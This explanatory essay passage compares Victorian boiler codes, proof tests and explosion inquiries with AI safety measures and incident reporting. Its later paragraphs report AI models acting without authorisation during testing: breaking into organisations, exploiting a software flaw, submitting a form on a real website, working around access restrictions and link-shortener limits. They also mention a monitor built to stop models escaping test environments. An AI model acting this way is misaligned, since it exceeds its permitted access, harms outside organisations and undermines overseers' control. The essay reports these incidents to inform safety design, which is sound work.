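The joint's strength is expressed as a fraction of the solid plate's, and the 5 is a factor of safety. A boiler 72 inches across, made of half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 psi and joints 82% as strong as the plate, has a calculated bursting pressure of 626 psi. Dividing by 5 gives a permitted working pressure of 125 psi.

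The code also dealt with dangers that the formula left out. In an older lap seam, one plate overlapped the next, so the shell was not quite round and flexed whenever the pressure changed. Cracks grew under the overlap, where inspectors could not see them. The code required shells more than 36 inches across to have plates that met edge to edge, with strips riveted over both sides of the joint. This removed the main cause of the cracks, so engineers did not need to calculate how fast they grew.

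Each finished boiler then had to pass a proof test with water at one and a half times its working pressure, or 188 psi in the example. Water stores little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. Inspectors regularly checked for later damage.

Engineers therefore made up for missing theory with large margins, safer designs, tests of every boiler and repeated inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory achieves, citing estimates that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that deeper understanding later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Better steel, codes and inspection arrived in the same period, so theory was not the only cause of the drop.

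A company can copy some of this for its payment agent by banning designs that let the model reach the bank directly, setting a low spending limit, and inspecting the records every week. The proof test is harder to copy. A boiler that holds 188 psi will also hold 125, because stress rises with pressure, but a model that rejects a clever fraudulent email may still act on a clumsy one of a different kind.

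### Public inquiries and incident reports

Code writers also need to know how products fail. Britain's Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 made owners report an explosion to the Board of Trade, a government department, within 24 hours. Officials could then hold an inquiry, and they published their findings, so engineers could see the same fault in boilers with many different owners.

AI incident reporting is developing quickly but depends much more on the companies. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but its definition excludes many less serious failures. Some disclosures have prompted others. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed an incident, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

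That search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three of the four break-ins. It missed some runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth. Anthropic discovered the missed runs while gathering records requested by METR, an outside organization. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person.

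Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers less serious events. Claude had done four kinds of thing without authorisation:

- run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool

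Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. It notified the government agencies whose websites were involved and briefed the White House. The report is evidence that a model may treat a restriction as an obstacle, so the owner of a payment agent has reason to enforce the spending rule with a gate instead of relying on instructions.

The report leaves out the organisations' names and some details, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for other developers to test for the same fault.

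Outside investigators can help because they can see details that a company withholds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Claude's usual safeguards against hacking were off. It published its findings in August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October alongside an independent report. If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 is consistent with a true rate of between 10% and 36% for that test. A rate for ordinary use would require a count of ordinary runs, just as estimating the chance of a boiler explosion requires a count of the boilers that did not burst as well as those that did.
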